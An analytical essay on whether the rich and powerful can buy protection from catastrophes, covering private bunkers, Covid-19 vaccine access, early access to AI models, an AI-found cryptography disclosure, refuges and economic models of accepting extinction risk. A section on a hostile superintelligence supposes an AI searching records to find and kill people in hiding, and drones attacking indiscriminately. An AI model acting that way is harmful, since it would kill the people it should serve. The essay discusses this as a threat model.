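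A job may also bring a place in a shelter. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023, according to people who were there. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The journalist Karen Hao first published the remark in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. According to Fortune (2025), Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that its creators would need protection. The bunker would therefore have shielded researchers mainly from other people. He added that entering it would be optional. There is no public evidence that OpenAI built such a bunker.

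The most quoted estimate of how common these preparations are comes from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who told The New Yorker in January 2017 that "fifty-plus percent" of Silicon Valley billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance". Stacy (2026) still cites the figure in *THE BUNKER CLASS* as a sign of a growing industry. But Hoffman was guessing about his peers, and he compared the decision to buying a holiday home. His figure may include many houses that the owners would have bought anyway, and it is weak evidence of how many billionaires have a sealed shelter today.

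In Blätter, a German magazine, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff recalls meeting a small group of very rich men who asked him where and how to build their bunkers. He does not name them, so nobody can check what they went on to build.

Der Spiegel returned to the subject in November 2026. According to Life.ru's Russian-language account, *Spiegel раскрыл, как «ИИ-князья» из Кремниевой долины готовятся к апокалипсису* (2026), the German magazine described Zuckerberg's ranch and Thiel's foreign properties, and repeated Altman's remarks from 2016. Those remarks do not show that Altman still keeps the supplies. The account also describes AI companies planning for a cyberattack that disables banks, the internet, power stations and water supplies at once. Unlike a private bunker, such planning might protect a company's customers as well as its owners.

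Governments have built shelters for officials too. During the Cold War, the United States secretly built one for Congress beneath the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, and kept it ready until a newspaper revealed it in 1992. Switzerland, by contrast, has roughly 9 million shelter places, enough for its whole population, because the law long required them in new buildings. The Swiss shelters are for war, but they show that a country can provide shelter as a public service.

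### Vaccines, clean air and the queue

Medicines and respirators are cheap compared with bunkers, but in an emergency there may not be enough of them at ordinary prices. If factories can produce enough doses to protect 1 percent of the population each week, and an epidemic peaks after 20 weeks, only the first fifth of the queue receives a dose before the peak. A person's place in the queue then matters far more than the ability to afford a $20 dose.

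Rich countries got Covid-19 vaccines first. In December 2020 the People's Vaccine Alliance, a group of campaigning organisations, calculated that rich countries with 14 percent of the world's people had bought 53 percent of the most promising vaccines. On 18 January 2021 the head of WHO, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 higher-income countries had given more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had given just 25. A year later, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about a tenth in low-income countries.

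Access to Covid-19 vaccines depended as much on control over factories as on the ability to pay. India, which is not a rich country but has some of the world's largest vaccine factories, restricted exports in the spring of 2021 when its own cases soared. Poorer countries that had relied on Indian doses had to wait.

More people died because of the delay. Watson and colleagues estimated in a 2022 Lancet Infectious Diseases modelling study that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. They calculated that nearly 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 percent of its population by the end of 2021.

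Death rates by national income are less straightforward. WHO estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) in 2020 and 2021. Dividing its estimate for each income group by that group's population gives the approximate rates below.

| Countries by income | Share of excess deaths | Excess deaths per 100,000 people over two years |
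|---|---|---|
| High | 15% | 180 |
| Upper-middle | 28% | 170 |
| Lower-middle | 53% | 240 |
| Low | 4% | 90 |

The poorest countries had the lowest rate, mainly because their populations are young and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people. Their records are also poor, so the estimate is uncertain. Levin and colleagues found in a 2022 BMJ Global Health paper, however, that an infection was roughly twice as likely to kill someone in a developing country as someone of the same age in a rich one.

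A similar gap appeared within England before there was a vaccine that richer people could get first. The Office for National Statistics found that, after adjusting for age, Covid-19 killed 55 people per 100,000 in the most deprived tenth of areas between 1 March and 17 April 2020, and 25 per 100,000 in the least deprived tenth. People in poorer areas were more likely to have jobs they could not do from home, live in crowded housing and have existing illnesses.

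These differences matter, but they would not be enough by themselves to insulate an elite. If a disease killed 60 percent of ordinary people, a favoured group with half the risk would still face a 30 percent chance of dying. The figures also compare whole countries and districts, so they don't measure how much safer the very richest people were.

Political office sometimes gave a much greater advantage. In October 2020 President Donald Trump received an experimental antibody treatment from the company Regeneron, seven weeks before US regulators authorised it for emergency use. In February 2021 Peruvians learned that 487 people, including a former president and government ministers, had quietly received extra doses that the Chinese company Sinopharm had sent with those for a clinical trial. Most Peruvians had no access to a vaccine at the time. Some jobs also gave people early access, but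 often for public health reasons. Many countries vaccinated health workers first because they were more exposed to the virus and patients needed them.

Respirators and filters are the easiest of these protections to provide in advance. A few masks cost about as much as a meal, and a reusable respirator with replaceable filters costs tens of dollars. Yet hospitals in several rich countries ran short of disposable respirators in early 2020, and some told staff to reuse them. People did not need great wealth or political influence to buy supplies before the shortage. A government could equip many more people by building a stockpile, if it also decided beforehand who would receive the equipment.

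### Access to stronger AI

Money is less useful for obtaining the strongest AI, because companies often keep a new model to themselves before selling access. During that time, a junior employee may be able to use a system that a billionaire outside the company cannot. A powerful model could help its users find weaknesses in their computers, identify a dangerous microbe or design a treatment.

In September 2026, a few weeks before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI said that it would soon release its Astra model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that only trusted testers would at first receive the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, because they had reached a "critical" level. The restriction gives those testers stronger tools than everyone else. It also keeps the tools from criminals, who could use them to find weaknesses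 to attack rather than repair.

The public benefits if the testers repair a widely used program, since everyone who installs the new version is safer, but most people gain little if the testers protect only their own networks. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that AI makes easier. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they called for collective action and named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. A hospital without specialist staff might understand such a warning and still be unable to act on it in time.

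### The cryptography disclosure

A case from December 2026 shows how a few organisations can learn of a danger first and prepare early. Banks, websites and governments depend on cryptography, which uses mathematics to keep information private and prove who sent it. Many are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, because a large enough quantum computer could break much of the older kind if anyone manages to build one.

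On 2 December, the NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer cryptographic methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight large technology companies backed the faster move that day: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

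Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted officials about what to reveal and when. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also planned to complete their own switch to safer standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to finish their most critical systems first.

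This gave insiders a head start, because the two companies and some officials knew which methods were weak, while others had to decide what to replace first without being told. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) argues that such knowledge is becoming the "private holding" of two laboratories and the officials they consult. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the head of Cloudflare, which carries and protects much of the web's traffic, said officials or companies had briefed the company too. Soghoian, a privacy researcher, understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

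Without details, outsiders guessed. A programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the weakness might lie in a common type of elliptic-curve cryptography, and the security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a similar claim from a source he considered reliable. Others feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the discoveries weaken the affected methods slightly or break them completely. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply during the week and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Advance knowledge could therefore have been worth a great deal of money, although this does not show that anyone traded on it.

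The companies defend limited disclosure as a way to protect everyone. They argue that finding a weakness early gives defenders time, while publishing a method of attack would also help criminals and hostile governments. Their earlier conduct supports this to some extent. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described new attacks on two algorithms. One was a proposed signature method and the other a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, so neither attack threatened a system in use. The company became secretive when the danger was greater, as one would expect if it wanted to prevent harm.

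Insiders can gain a head start even when secrecy also helps outsiders. Suppose that replacing the weak cryptography takes everyone 12 months. If the discoverers publish everything, attackers can use the method after one month, and everyone is exposed for the remaining 11. If the discoverers keep it secret, attackers need 12 months to find it. Insiders who start at once finish just in time, while outsiders who start three months later are exposed for three months. If secrecy led outsiders to wait a whole year before starting, they would be exposed for 12 months, one month longer than under full publication. Secrecy helps outsiders only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays the outsiders' own repairs.

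Nobody outside the circle can work out the delays, because the companies have not said exactly when they made the discoveries. Outsiders' delay could be short, because the newer standards are public, the government has told everyone to adopt them, and the NSA's guidance for sensitive networks lists several older methods to remove. But small organisations may struggle to move as fast as two of the world's leading AI companies. Soghoian warns that a rushed change could disable important systems, so knowing exactly what to replace would be an advantage even after the public warning.

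Protection against a microbe would be harder to share than a safer cryptographic standard, which everyone can adopt without taking it from anyone else. If the companies had instead discovered a deadly new virus, officials could have published a vaccine's recipe on the first day, but until factories could make enough for everyone, each dose an insider took would have left one fewer for the rest.

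## Whether private shelter would work against each danger

A private shelter saves its owner only if several things go right in turn. The owner must hear of the danger in time, reach the shelter, keep the danger out and have supplies that last until it is safe to leave. Suppose that the chance of a timely warning is 60 percent, the chance of arriving is 70 percent, the chance that the shelter stays sealed is 80 percent and the chance that the supplies last is 50 percent. The chance that the whole plan works is then

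0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 percent.

These numbers are invented, and the steps are not independent. A disaster that moves too fast for a warning may also close the airports, and people who arrive late are more likely to bring an infection with them. Multiplying gives the right answer only if each figure is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. If each figure describes its step alone, the overall chance of success could be anywhere from zero, if the failures happen on different occasions, to 50 percent, if they tend to happen together.

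The plan's value also depends on how people fare outside. If owners whose plans fail have the same chance of survival as everyone else, the plan raises an owner's chance from 40 to 50 percent in a disaster that kills 60 percent of people, and from 1 to about 18 percent in one that kills 99 percent. A shelter therefore makes the most difference in the worst disasters, as long as it still works in them.

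### A pandemic

A germ that spreads only between people cannot reach a group that meets nobody, so distance provides most of the protection. A farmhouse miles from its neighbours hardly needs filtered air. A shelter in a city may need it, but good filters are cheap and stop more than 99.9 percent of airborne particles.

The weak point is the door. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, describes an engineered microbe that kills most of its victims, spreads through the air and becomes contagious long before anyone feels ill. People could carry it into a shelter without knowing. If 1 percent of the population has such an infection when 75 residents arrive at a converted missile silo, and their infections are independent, the chance that at least one of them brings it in is

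1 − 0.99^75 ≈ 53 percent.

If they arrive when only one person in a thousand has it, the chance is 7 percent.

Quarantine on entry can keep out a disease that newcomers carry without symptoms. Newcomers stay apart from the residents and from one another, in rooms with separate air, for longer than the disease can remain hidden. If they mix, a single infection restarts the wait for all of them. Few family bunkers have enough space to isolate people this way.

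Jebari proposes an underground refuge that people already occupy when the pandemic begins, which removes the first two steps of the chain. About 150 people, chosen at random like jurors, would move in after at least a few weeks in quarantine and be replaced every year or so. They could seal the door from inside, and might need a majority vote to open it. An ordinary private shelter, by contrast, is empty until its owner arrives from places where the disease is already spreading. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, warn that an owner who flies in with family could endanger a crew that was safe until then.

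The group must then stay isolated until the germ dies out or a vaccine arrives. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and most people waited longer for a dose. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, notes that shelters generally hold no more than about a year of food. That might be enough for one large wave, but not for a disease that keeps returning. Sheltering only postpones the risk for people who leave too early, because they have no immunity.

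Whole regions can isolate themselves too. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) compares places that kept Covid-19 out for most of two years. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 8,010 in New South Wales, on the other side of the country. Western Australia's death rate was 0.34 per 100,000, compared with 255 in the United States. Despite its land borders with 14 countries, China also reported very few cases, though outsiders suspected it was undercounting.

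Baum and Adams call such places "open" refuges if they keep some contact with the outside and suppress the outbreaks that result. An open refuge can keep trading and treating the sick, and may develop a vaccine, none of which a sealed bunker can easily do. But it has to maintain its controls. When China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, the virus spread through most of the country within weeks. Most people had at least been vaccinated by then.

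According to Turchin and Green, quarantine spared the islands of American Samoa and New Caledonia any deaths from the influenza of 1918. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. Nick Wilson, a public health physician in New Zealand, argues that a closed, self-sufficient island could shelter a technically skilled population able to repopulate the Earth (Global Voices, *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?*, 2020). *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked 20 island states. A later ranking used 14 factors, such as education, military strength and health security, and put Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Japan and Cuba at the top, according to Newswise.

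The 2020 study left open whether an island could close its borders fast enough. Turchin and Green suggest that New Zealand might have to block its runways. They prefer much more remote places, such as the Kerguelen Islands in the southern Indian Ocean, which have no airport and are about 3,000 kilometres from the nearest permanent settlement. The islands have about 45 residents at a scientific station and some 3,000 sheep. Even there, migratory birds could bring influenza, and survivors might struggle to leave because the islands have no large trees for building ships.

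### Mirror bacteria and other lasting changes

People may be able to wait out a pandemic in a private shelter, but mirror bacteria that had become established in soil and water would still be there even fifty years later.

*Last Line of Defense*, published by Horn in December 2024, proposed a cheap shelter against them. Horn had started a company to sell such shelters but thinks that most effort should go into prevention. The design is an inflatable plastic tent inside a larger building, such as a garage or warehouse. A fan draws air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure in the tent higher than outside, so air leaks out through small holes rather than in. The outer building shields the tent from strong gusts of wind, which could reverse the flow.

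Horn calculates how good the filters must be. Four people, each allowed a generous 40 cubic metres of fresh air a day, would need about 58,000 cubic metres a year, which Horn rounds up to 100,000. Dust storms have carried up to 10 million living microbes per cubic metre. If the air were always that bad, a trillion (10^12) microbes would reach the filters in a year. To keep the chance of even one getting through to 1 percent, the filters must let through no more than one in 10^14.

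A single filter that lets through one particle in 2,000 is not nearly enough, but putting filters in a row multiplies their effect. In theory, five would let through about one particle in 3 × 10^16, but measured results are worse. When the Los Alamos laboratory tested rows of filters meant to stop plutonium dust, they let through one particle in 10^12 on average and one in 10^10 at worst. At the average rate, one bacterium would enter Horn's tent each year, and at the worst rate, about 100 would. Horn expects that filters can reach the target, but these tests did not show that they can. However, a permanent dust storm outside is an extreme assumption, and so is Horn's premise that a single bacterium would kill everyone inside.

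Keeping the air clean is also easier than removing waste or going outside. The residents have to push out up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back. The best protective suits that Horn found let in about one particle in 50,000, so every trip outside is far riskier than staying in. One reader pointed out in a reply to *Last Line of Defense* that the shelter would be hard to test, because people already carry so many bacteria that one more would go unnoticed. Another objected that the greatest danger may be to the food supply, which a tent does not protect.

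Shelters are harder to sustain the longer the danger lasts. A shelter with a 1 percent chance of fatal contamination each year has about a 39 percent chance over fifty years, and its residents would need fifty years of food. Horn sees shelters as a way to keep more people alive while others find a way to live outside again, and does not expect humanity to be able to wait inside until the problem goes away. The plan therefore depends on researchers and factories that also survive. Without them, a bunker with five years of supplies delays its owner's death by about five years. The same applies to any other lasting change that makes the outside world deadly.

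This kind of protection need not be limited to billionaires. Horn estimates that materials for a six-person tent, including a year's food, would cost about $7,700 per person. A government could provide many of these shelters if it started before the bacteria spread.

### A hostile superintelligence

A bunker protects people by letting them outlast a danger, but a superintelligence can also wait. The pseudonymous forum writer A. Nobody argues that no bunker would work against a superintelligence that wanted everybody dead. The world outside would never become safe again, the owner would depend on equipment and specialists from an economy that no longer existed, and the AI could search until it found every hiding place.

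Even a slow search would probably find a private shelter eventually. If an AI had a 10 percent chance of finding a particular shelter each year, the chance of discovery would be 52 percent within seven years and 88 percent within twenty. Building a shelter also creates records. Journalists were able to describe Mark Zuckerberg's because his builders had filed planning documents, and contractors and suppliers have records of their own. An AI with access to those records would need to do little physical searching.

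Hiding might still help in a few narrower cases, such as against an AI that is indifferent to people. Turchin and Green suggest that hunting down small groups in remote places might take too many resources if they posed no immediate risk, though they add that the AI's calculation might change. A. Nobody rejects this exception, arguing that even a tiny chance that survivors would one day threaten the AI would be a reason to kill them. That argument is convincing only if the added safety is worth more to the AI than the resources needed to kill them. Killing them might take very little effort for an AI that controlled the whole planet, but more for one still fighting rivals. An indifferent AI could also kill people in hiding without looking for them, by taking the land and sunlight they depended on.

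The second case is a real danger, but it involves an AI with limited abilities rather than a superintelligence. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of drones that receives a wrong command or catches a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. People on an island with no robots might survive until the drones ran out of fuel, batteries or ammunition.

Hiding could also work if other people or a rival AI soon stopped the attacker. An ordinary bunker with a year's food would then be useful. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent a year, the bunker would have about a 95 percent chance of staying hidden for six months.

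### Guards, doctors and spare parts

Five rich men from the world of hedge funds once asked Douglas Rushkoff for advice on bunkers, and they were most worried about their own guards. Rushkoff writes in *Survival of the Richest* that the head of a brokerage firm, who had almost finished building an underground bunker, asked him, "How do I maintain authority over my security force after the event?" By "the event" the men meant whatever disaster brought society down.

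The question took up the rest of the hour. The men wondered how to pay guards once money was worthless, and what would stop the guards from choosing their own leader. They considered locking up the food with combinations only they knew, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and building robots to replace them. Rushkoff advised them to start treating their guards like family now. They were amused but not persuaded. In Next Big Idea Club's *How the Mega-Rich Plan to Outsmart Doomsday*, Rushkoff says he later found out that at least two of the five were billionaires. The story rests on his word, and although it is evidence of what a few rich men feared, it doesn't show how guards would behave.

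Shelter owners have reason to fear their own guards. Hanson (2007) explains in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* that people keep agreements partly because they expect to need one another's trust later. In a severe crisis, the immediate gain from cheating matters more to them. Once people expect others to cheat, they may stop trusting bank accounts and even paper money. An owner would then have only food and shelter to offer armed guards, who could take both by force.

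The men's own solutions have obvious problems. A secret combination gives the guards a reason to keep the owner alive, but also a reason to force the number out of him, and everyone may starve if he dies first. Robots need spare parts, and they would be a liability if an AI had taken control of machines.

Treating guards well is a better plan, but it takes space. Suppose a family of five stores enough food for itself for five years and wants two guards on duty at all times. If each guard works 42 hours a week, the family needs eight guards. If each guard brings a partner and two children, the shelter has to feed 37 people, and the food runs out in about eight months.

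The family would also need other people's skills. Jebari's refuge includes engineers, doctors, psychologists and people who can grow food indoors. A family bunker may have none of them, so a burst appendix or a broken pump could be fatal. Spare parts help for a while, but batteries can fail in storage and rubber seals become brittle.

Some critics describe a "bunker fallacy", the belief that a complicated shelter will work in a catastrophe even though nobody has ever lived in it. A Salon commentary, *If the ultra-rich want to escape from reality — good riddance*, makes a similar point about failing air filters and rodents eating the stores. The best-known trial of sealed living, Biosphere 2, supports the critics. Eight people spent two years in this huge glass enclosure in Arizona in the early 1990s. Oxygen fell so low that the managers had to pump more in, food was short, and the crew split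 into factions.

The argument is weaker against a simple shelter used for a few days or weeks, since people have often survived wars and storms in them. It is strongest against a bunker that must work for years without help. Owners could reduce the risk by living in their shelters for long periods in normal times. Hanson recommends such trials for refuges, with people who then have to support themselves by simple means.

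### What refuges would add

Hanson and Jebari want refuges to preserve humanity, not to save a particular family. Hanson's case depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. Let T be the world's population and S the severity of a disaster, measured by the number of people it would kill if there were no limit. If everyone is equally vulnerable, nobody survives once S reaches T. If people differ a great deal, Hanson's alternative formula gives

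survivors = T² / (T + S).

A disaster with S equal to T then leaves half of humanity alive, and one 99 times as severe leaves 1 percent.

When Hanson extends the historical pattern of war deaths to the largest possible wars, the first assumption gives a yearly chance of extinction of about one in a thousand, and the second gives less than one in three million. Refuges make sense mainly under the second assumption, because there might then be only slightly too few survivors for humanity to continue. In Hanson's example, doubling the number of survivors would make extinction about 25 percent less frequent. No war has come close to the size he considers, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.

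Hanson would hide refuges from looters, perhaps deep in a mine, and fill them with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since a tiny group could not run modern machines. Jebari would store tools, manuals and enough supplies for decades, and power the refuge with a small nuclear reactor. He compares the cost to that of a large missile submarine, about $2 billion, and says even ten times as much would be far cheaper than a Moon colony. He mainly wants protection against disasters that nobody has foreseen. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) set a stricter standard in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, where the best refuge would be completely cut off from the Earth's surface, either underground, underwater or in space.

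Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is more doubtful. He describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive, and that they can then help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone. In most catastrophes, one of the last two conditions would not hold.

| Type of catastrophe | Beckstead's examples | What a refuge would add |
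|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion | Almost nothing, because the people inside die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Almost nothing, because enough people survive anyway |
| Lasting damage to the environment | Climate change, a nearby exploding star | Little, because the problem is still there when people come out |
| A short period of intense destruction | A pandemic engineered to kill everyone, bombs that spread long-lasting radiation | Possibly the only survivors, but this is unlikely |
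| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, huge eruption, nuclear war | A hidden food supply that a small group need not share |
| Social collapse | An extreme pandemic or war | An organised group with food and skills in one place |

Some people already have part of the protection a refuge would provide. Beckstead lists government bunkers, Switzerland's public shelters and private shelters. About 10,000 people have access to one company's shelters. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, which usually carry more than 100 people each and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples live without modern supplies, and a refuge would hold the only survivors only if a disaster reached all of them. In a famine, an armed group that seized a grain store might survive as well as people in a refuge.

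Beckstead sees some advantages in refuges. If modern industry arose only through a rare combination of ideas and habits, isolated peoples might never rebuild it, while people in a well-stocked refuge might. Scattered survivors might also struggle to organise. Still, he guesses that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear risk and emergency food production would do more good.

Turchin and Green reply that very large disasters are much rarer than slightly smaller ones. Many disasters that would kill everyone without a refuge may therefore be only slightly too severe to survive, and a refuge could keep some people alive. This is a fair point about pandemics and volcanoes, but it does little to answer Beckstead on runaway AI, an opponent that could respond to whatever people build.

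### Bunkers or remote communities?

In a pandemic, remote communities have advantages that are hard to buy. They are already isolated, grow or catch much of their own food, and don't have to pay guards. But remoteness doesn't protect them once the disease arrives. The 1918 influenza killed about 200 of the roughly 260 inhabitants of Okak, a settlement on the coast of Labrador.

A rich person could therefore have better odds than a member of any one remote community, even though remote communities are more likely to provide some of the survivors. Suppose each of 100 communities independently has a 10 percent chance of escaping the disease. A person in one of them has a worse chance than the bunker owner with the 17 percent plan, but the chance that at least one community escapes is over 99.99 percent. An island that can feed itself, close its harbour and run a hospital would probably be safer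 than either.

If mirror bacteria spread through soil, water and wildlife, the advantage would shift to people with filtered air and stored food. Remote communities that live off the land would be exposed as soon as the bacteria reached their area. The rich would probably live longer, but perhaps only by a few years unless someone found a way to make the outside safe.

Neither bunker owners nor remote communities could expect to survive a superintelligence determined to find everyone. If it was limited or indifferent, remote communities would probably do better, because they need fewer supplies and pose less of a threat. A bunker whose owner runs an AI company would be a much more likely target than a fishing village.

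## Whether protected decision-makers would accept more risk

A shelter can endanger everyone else if it leads its owner to take a risk they would otherwise refuse, even if the shelter never saves anyone. How much difference the shelter makes depends on how much risk people would accept without protection, which may be a lot, even for someone who cares about everyone equally.

### A planner without a shelter

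Economists often imagine a "social planner" who chooses for a whole society and weights everyone's well-being equally. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) gives such a planner an AI that raises consumption per person by about 10 percent each year it runs. Each year also carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction, a figure Jones invented to illustrate the trade-off. After T years, the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−0.01T), and if it has, consumption per person has grown by a factor of exp(0.1T).

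The planner should keep the AI running while another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile if

0.10 > 0.01 × v,

which means that v must be below 10. Jones puts v at about 6 for an average American, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is around $40,000. The planner therefore switches the AI on. As people grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. The planner stops when it reaches 10.

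How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists call risk aversion. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer and accepting a 33 percent chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, the well-being that money can bring has a ceiling. The planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts in either case, because 0.02 × 6 is already more than 0.10.

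Jones also considers a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent or more. The table shows the highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept.

| What a successful AI brings | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 93% | 7% | 3% |
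| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |

When well-being has a ceiling, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble, but longer life justifies a much larger one because extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do. In this model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) find a far stricter limit in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their main case, where growth rises to 30 percent a year and risk aversion is 1.5, the planner refuses any immediate risk of extinction above 0.28 percent. If the AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner would accept it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. At a risk aversion of 1, however, the limit on immediate risk rises to 45 percent.

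The 0.28 percent limit depends heavily on how good life already is. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to stay alive, as if someone with $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, such people already have more than 99 percent of the well-being that money could ever bring, so growth could add almost nothing. If they consumed 16 times the minimum, which would match Jones's value for a year of life, the same calculation would give a limit of about 16 percent.

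Growiec and Prettner's advice to spend more on safety depends less on the assumed level of risk aversion. Even at a risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With 30 percent growth, consumption would return to its old level in about seven years. A planner who can spend money to reduce the risk should do so before accepting it.

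### Bostrom's argument for an early launch

Both economic models compare AI with a future in which humanity carries on safely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that individual people are not safe, since about 170,000 die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

His simplest calculation counts only the remaining years of people who are alive now. They can expect about 40 more years on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. With a probability x that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises life expectancy if

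(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97 percent passes the test. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then considers the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and each year of work removes 5 percent of what remains, his formula puts the best launch date about nine years away, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting one more year would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people would die during that year and miss a 68 percent chance of a very long life, so the loss would slightly outweigh the gain. If people discount future years by 3 percent a year, the best date moves to about 15 years away and the risk at launch falls to 23 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, launching at once is best with or without the discount.

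In more detailed versions, the best choice is often to pause for some months or a few years after a superintelligence is ready but before releasing it. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could use the pause to study the actual system, so each month of work would probably improve safety more than it does now.

The most important objection to the calculation is that it leaves out what people care about besides their own years of life. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that people may also want to live in a world they understand, or want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Another critic says the assumptions determine the answer, because if only the lives of existing people count, and only AI can greatly extend them, then betting almost everything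 on AI follows. Bostrom replies that he regards this view as only one part of ethics, but one that deserves study. He adds that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations.

That reply describes budgets fairly, but people who neglect the distant future may still object strongly to ending it. In the arithmetic, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 97 percent of people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of humanity killed. Jones's planner also treats the two outcomes as equivalent, although Jones acknowledges that many people would not. Few people would approve a plan to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries.

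Other participants argue that the comparison omits important possibilities. The powerful might align AI with themselves and dominate everyone else, an outcome that could be worse than death for many. Medical advances might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such advances would make a longer wait worthwhile, and says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

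These models show that a united and well-meaning world could knowingly accept a 20 or 30 percent risk of extinction, even without the pressure of a race. Its people might want an end to ageing and disease enough to take the gamble. They would have a good reason to refuse if they expected slower, safer medicine to bring similar benefits.

Decision-makers who cared more about future generations would not always be more cautious. Jones considers a planner with a risk aversion of 2 and an AI that brings unlimited wealth. If the AI does not lengthen life, giving more weight to future generations lowers the highest risk the planner would accept from 7 to 3 percent. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises that limit from 30 to 91 percent, because later generations would live longer too.

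### What a shelter changes

Now suppose that the decision-maker thinks only of their own prospects and expects some protection. Let G be what they gain if the project succeeds, L what they would lose by dying, and s their believed chance of surviving a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is r, the gamble looks worthwhile when

(1 − r) × G > r × (1 − s) × L,

or, after rearranging, when

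r < G / (G + L(1 − s)).

The table uses a gain worth a tenth of the loss. Its last column assumes that a survivor also loses half of what they value, such as friends, work, medicine and a society to live in.

| Believed chance of survival | Highest acceptable risk | If survivors lose half of what they value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 9% |
| 17% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 14% |
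| 100% | 100% | 17% |

The shelter plan with a 17 percent chance of working barely changes the choice. Someone 80 percent confident that their shelter would work would accept more than three times as much risk, but only if they expected to enjoy life afterwards almost as much as before. A person who expects a ruined world would refuse any risk above 17 percent, even with a perfect shelter.

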